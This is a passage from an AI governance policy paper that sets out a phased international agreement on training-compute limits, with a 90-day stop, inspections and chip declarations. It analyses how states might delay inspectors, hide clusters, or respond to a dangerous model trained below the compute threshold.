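| Day 90 | The follower declares every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, and admits inspectors | Inspectors from the leader | The leader declares its clusters, admits inspectors, and lets the follower's companies rent computing power | The late side's sites stay off; the other's restart once inspected; rentals wait for the follower's declaration |
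| Day 90 | The wider group reports all sales of AI chips | Both leading states, by comparing buyers' and sellers' records | The leading states share test results on dangerous models | The late side receives no chips or test results until it reports |
| One year | The follower gives a joint inspectorate a legal right of entry and declares clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents | The joint inspectorate | The leader does the same and licenses a fixed number of chips for the follower's inspected sites | Teams from the two states carry on; licences wait |
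| Three years | Both fit new chips with location checks and let inspectors re-run samples of training | The joint inspectorate | The same | Limits stay where they are, and inspectors keep counting by hand |

The first-day stop needs little administration. Each government lists its data centres that draw more than 100 MW and mainly train models, and orders their owners to cut the power. Data centres that mainly serve customers stay on. Scher and Thiergart rate such a shutdown highly because power readings or thermal images can confirm it. The stop takes effect by provisional application, and a government can leave with 30 days' notice.

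The stop lasts at most 90 days because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, about the largest that satellites might miss, would need about 120 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that began cheating with one such cluster on the first day could not pass that limit before inspectors were due. Renewing the stop every 30 days also keeps the leader's early risk small, as the step-size condition requires. If the leader catches a violation within the month, it loses at most one month of its 6- to 12-month lead.

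From day 90, a listed site may resume training once the other side's inspectors are inside, up to a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run. The inspectors' report ends the shutdown without another vote, much as the IAEA's report triggered sanctions relief for Iran. The two leading states use their own inspectors at first because, as Baker and colleagues note, a third party may take longer to set up. If a state is invited to inspect and sends nobody within 14 days, inspectors from the wider group can approve the site, so a state cannot keep a rival's site shut down by refusing to inspect it.

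The leader offers rented computing power first and chips only after a year, because it can cut off a rental within a day but can't recall a delivered chip. It could therefore withdraw rentals after a small breach. The follower also needs an amnesty for smuggled chips, because otherwise it would have a strong reason to leave them off its declaration.

A listed site without inspectors stays off. If the joint inspectorate never opens, teams from the two leading states keep doing its work. If a government shuts those teams out too, its listed sites stay off, and switching one on would be a breach that satellites could detect. The threshold and the ceiling expire after three years unless both states renew them, so neither state can use an unfinished inspectorate to keep the other under limits forever. The three-year review would also settle the conditions for relaxing the limits. Holds on dangerous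 models and the duty to give warnings do not expire.

### One side stops but delays the inspectors

Suppose the follower switches off its sites on the first day, and satellites show them cooling. The leader names its inspectors on day 60. By day 90, none of them has a visa, and the follower says it must first amend its secrecy laws.

Meanwhile, the follower's inspectors have visited the leader's sites, which restart on day 91. The follower's sites stay off, so it loses a month of training for every month of delay while its rival moves ahead. It also gets no rented computing power. If its stop is genuine, it has a strong reason to amend the law quickly or to accept inspectors from the wider group in the meantime. The leader doesn't have to decide whether the excuse is honest, and the agreement doesn't have to treat a ministry's delay as a material breach.

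The delay is more dangerous if the follower is hiding a cluster, because that cluster could pass the threshold by day 120. The leader should therefore spend days 90 to 120 working through the responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous evidence. It would ask for an explanation, then for a focused investigation of any suspicious site, and then for more intrusive checks at that site alone. A temporary shutdown or a partial penalty would come last. If the follower refuses all of these, the leader can suspend its own ceiling at inspected sites.

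The leader could also exploit this rule. Because the leader gains from the follower's delay, it might name inspectors whom the follower is bound to refuse, such as known intelligence officers. A limit on refusals alone does not solve this. The agreement could let each state reject two lists and then have the wider group choose the inspectors.

If the leader is late, the same rule keeps its sites off while the follower trains. The leader would probably hurry, since it has more to lose. But it may also be the state that can best manage without a deal, and it could give its 30 days' notice instead.

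### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose one of the follower's companies uses a better method to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Nobody has broken a rule, but a month later testers find that the model can break into well-defended networks without help.

The follower warns the leader within 24 hours. Both governments then place a 14-day hold on the model, barring anyone from releasing it or training it further, and testing institutes in both countries repeat the test. If the institutes confirm the finding or still disagree after 14 days, the hold continues, so the company gains nothing by prolonging the argument. If the company has already published the weights, a hold achieves little, and the warning is useful mainly because it gives others time to repair their defences.

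The two states could then lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP without going back to their legislatures, but this would make hidden chips much harder to find. A cheat would need only 1,000 H100s to pass the new limit in 120 days, compared with 10,000 for the old one. Those 1,000 chips draw about 1 MW, far below what satellites reliably detect. Inspectors would have to bring forward the declaration of smaller clusters, which the schedule sets at one year, and even an honest government might not finish in time. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method stops working its enforcement breaking point, and one better training method could push the agreement past it.

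The hold would also cause a political problem. If it applied only to this model, the follower would suspect a commercial motive. A fair rule would cover every model with the same ability, but a leader that is months ahead probably has such models already, perhaps in use by paying customers. The leader would prefer to require safeguards, such as restricted access, that it already has and the follower's company may not. The parties should therefore agree in advance which safeguards end a hold, so that they aren't negotiating the standard when one of them already meets it.

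### Where the schedule breaks

The weakest assumption is that a cheat has only one hidden cluster. If developers can train efficiently across distant sites, ten clusters of 10,000 H100s, each as hard to detect as a single one, could together pass the original threshold in about 12 days. A state could also train at the sites that serve customers, which the first-day stop leaves running. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips there, but probably not in the first 90 days. Until then, the leader would depend on employees and its own intelligence agencies to detect cheating, and a leader that trusted neither should insist on a shorter stop.

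The stop also does not cover research or existing models. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay (Section 1) suggests that 90 days without large runs would do little by themselves to postpone dangerous capabilities. They would mainly give the inspectors time to start and show each government whether the other will switch anything off. For the stop itself to reduce the danger, it would have to extend to AI-driven research, which is much harder to verify.

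Domestic law could prevent the schedule from starting. In 2026 US officials got a company to delay a model's release, but it isn't clear that existing law would let a president order private data centres to shut down for 90 days. Companies could agree by contract to obey such an order, as part of an arrangement like the White House Accord. The follower would then be relying on promises American companies had made to their own government, and would want to see those contracts before cutting the power at its own sites.
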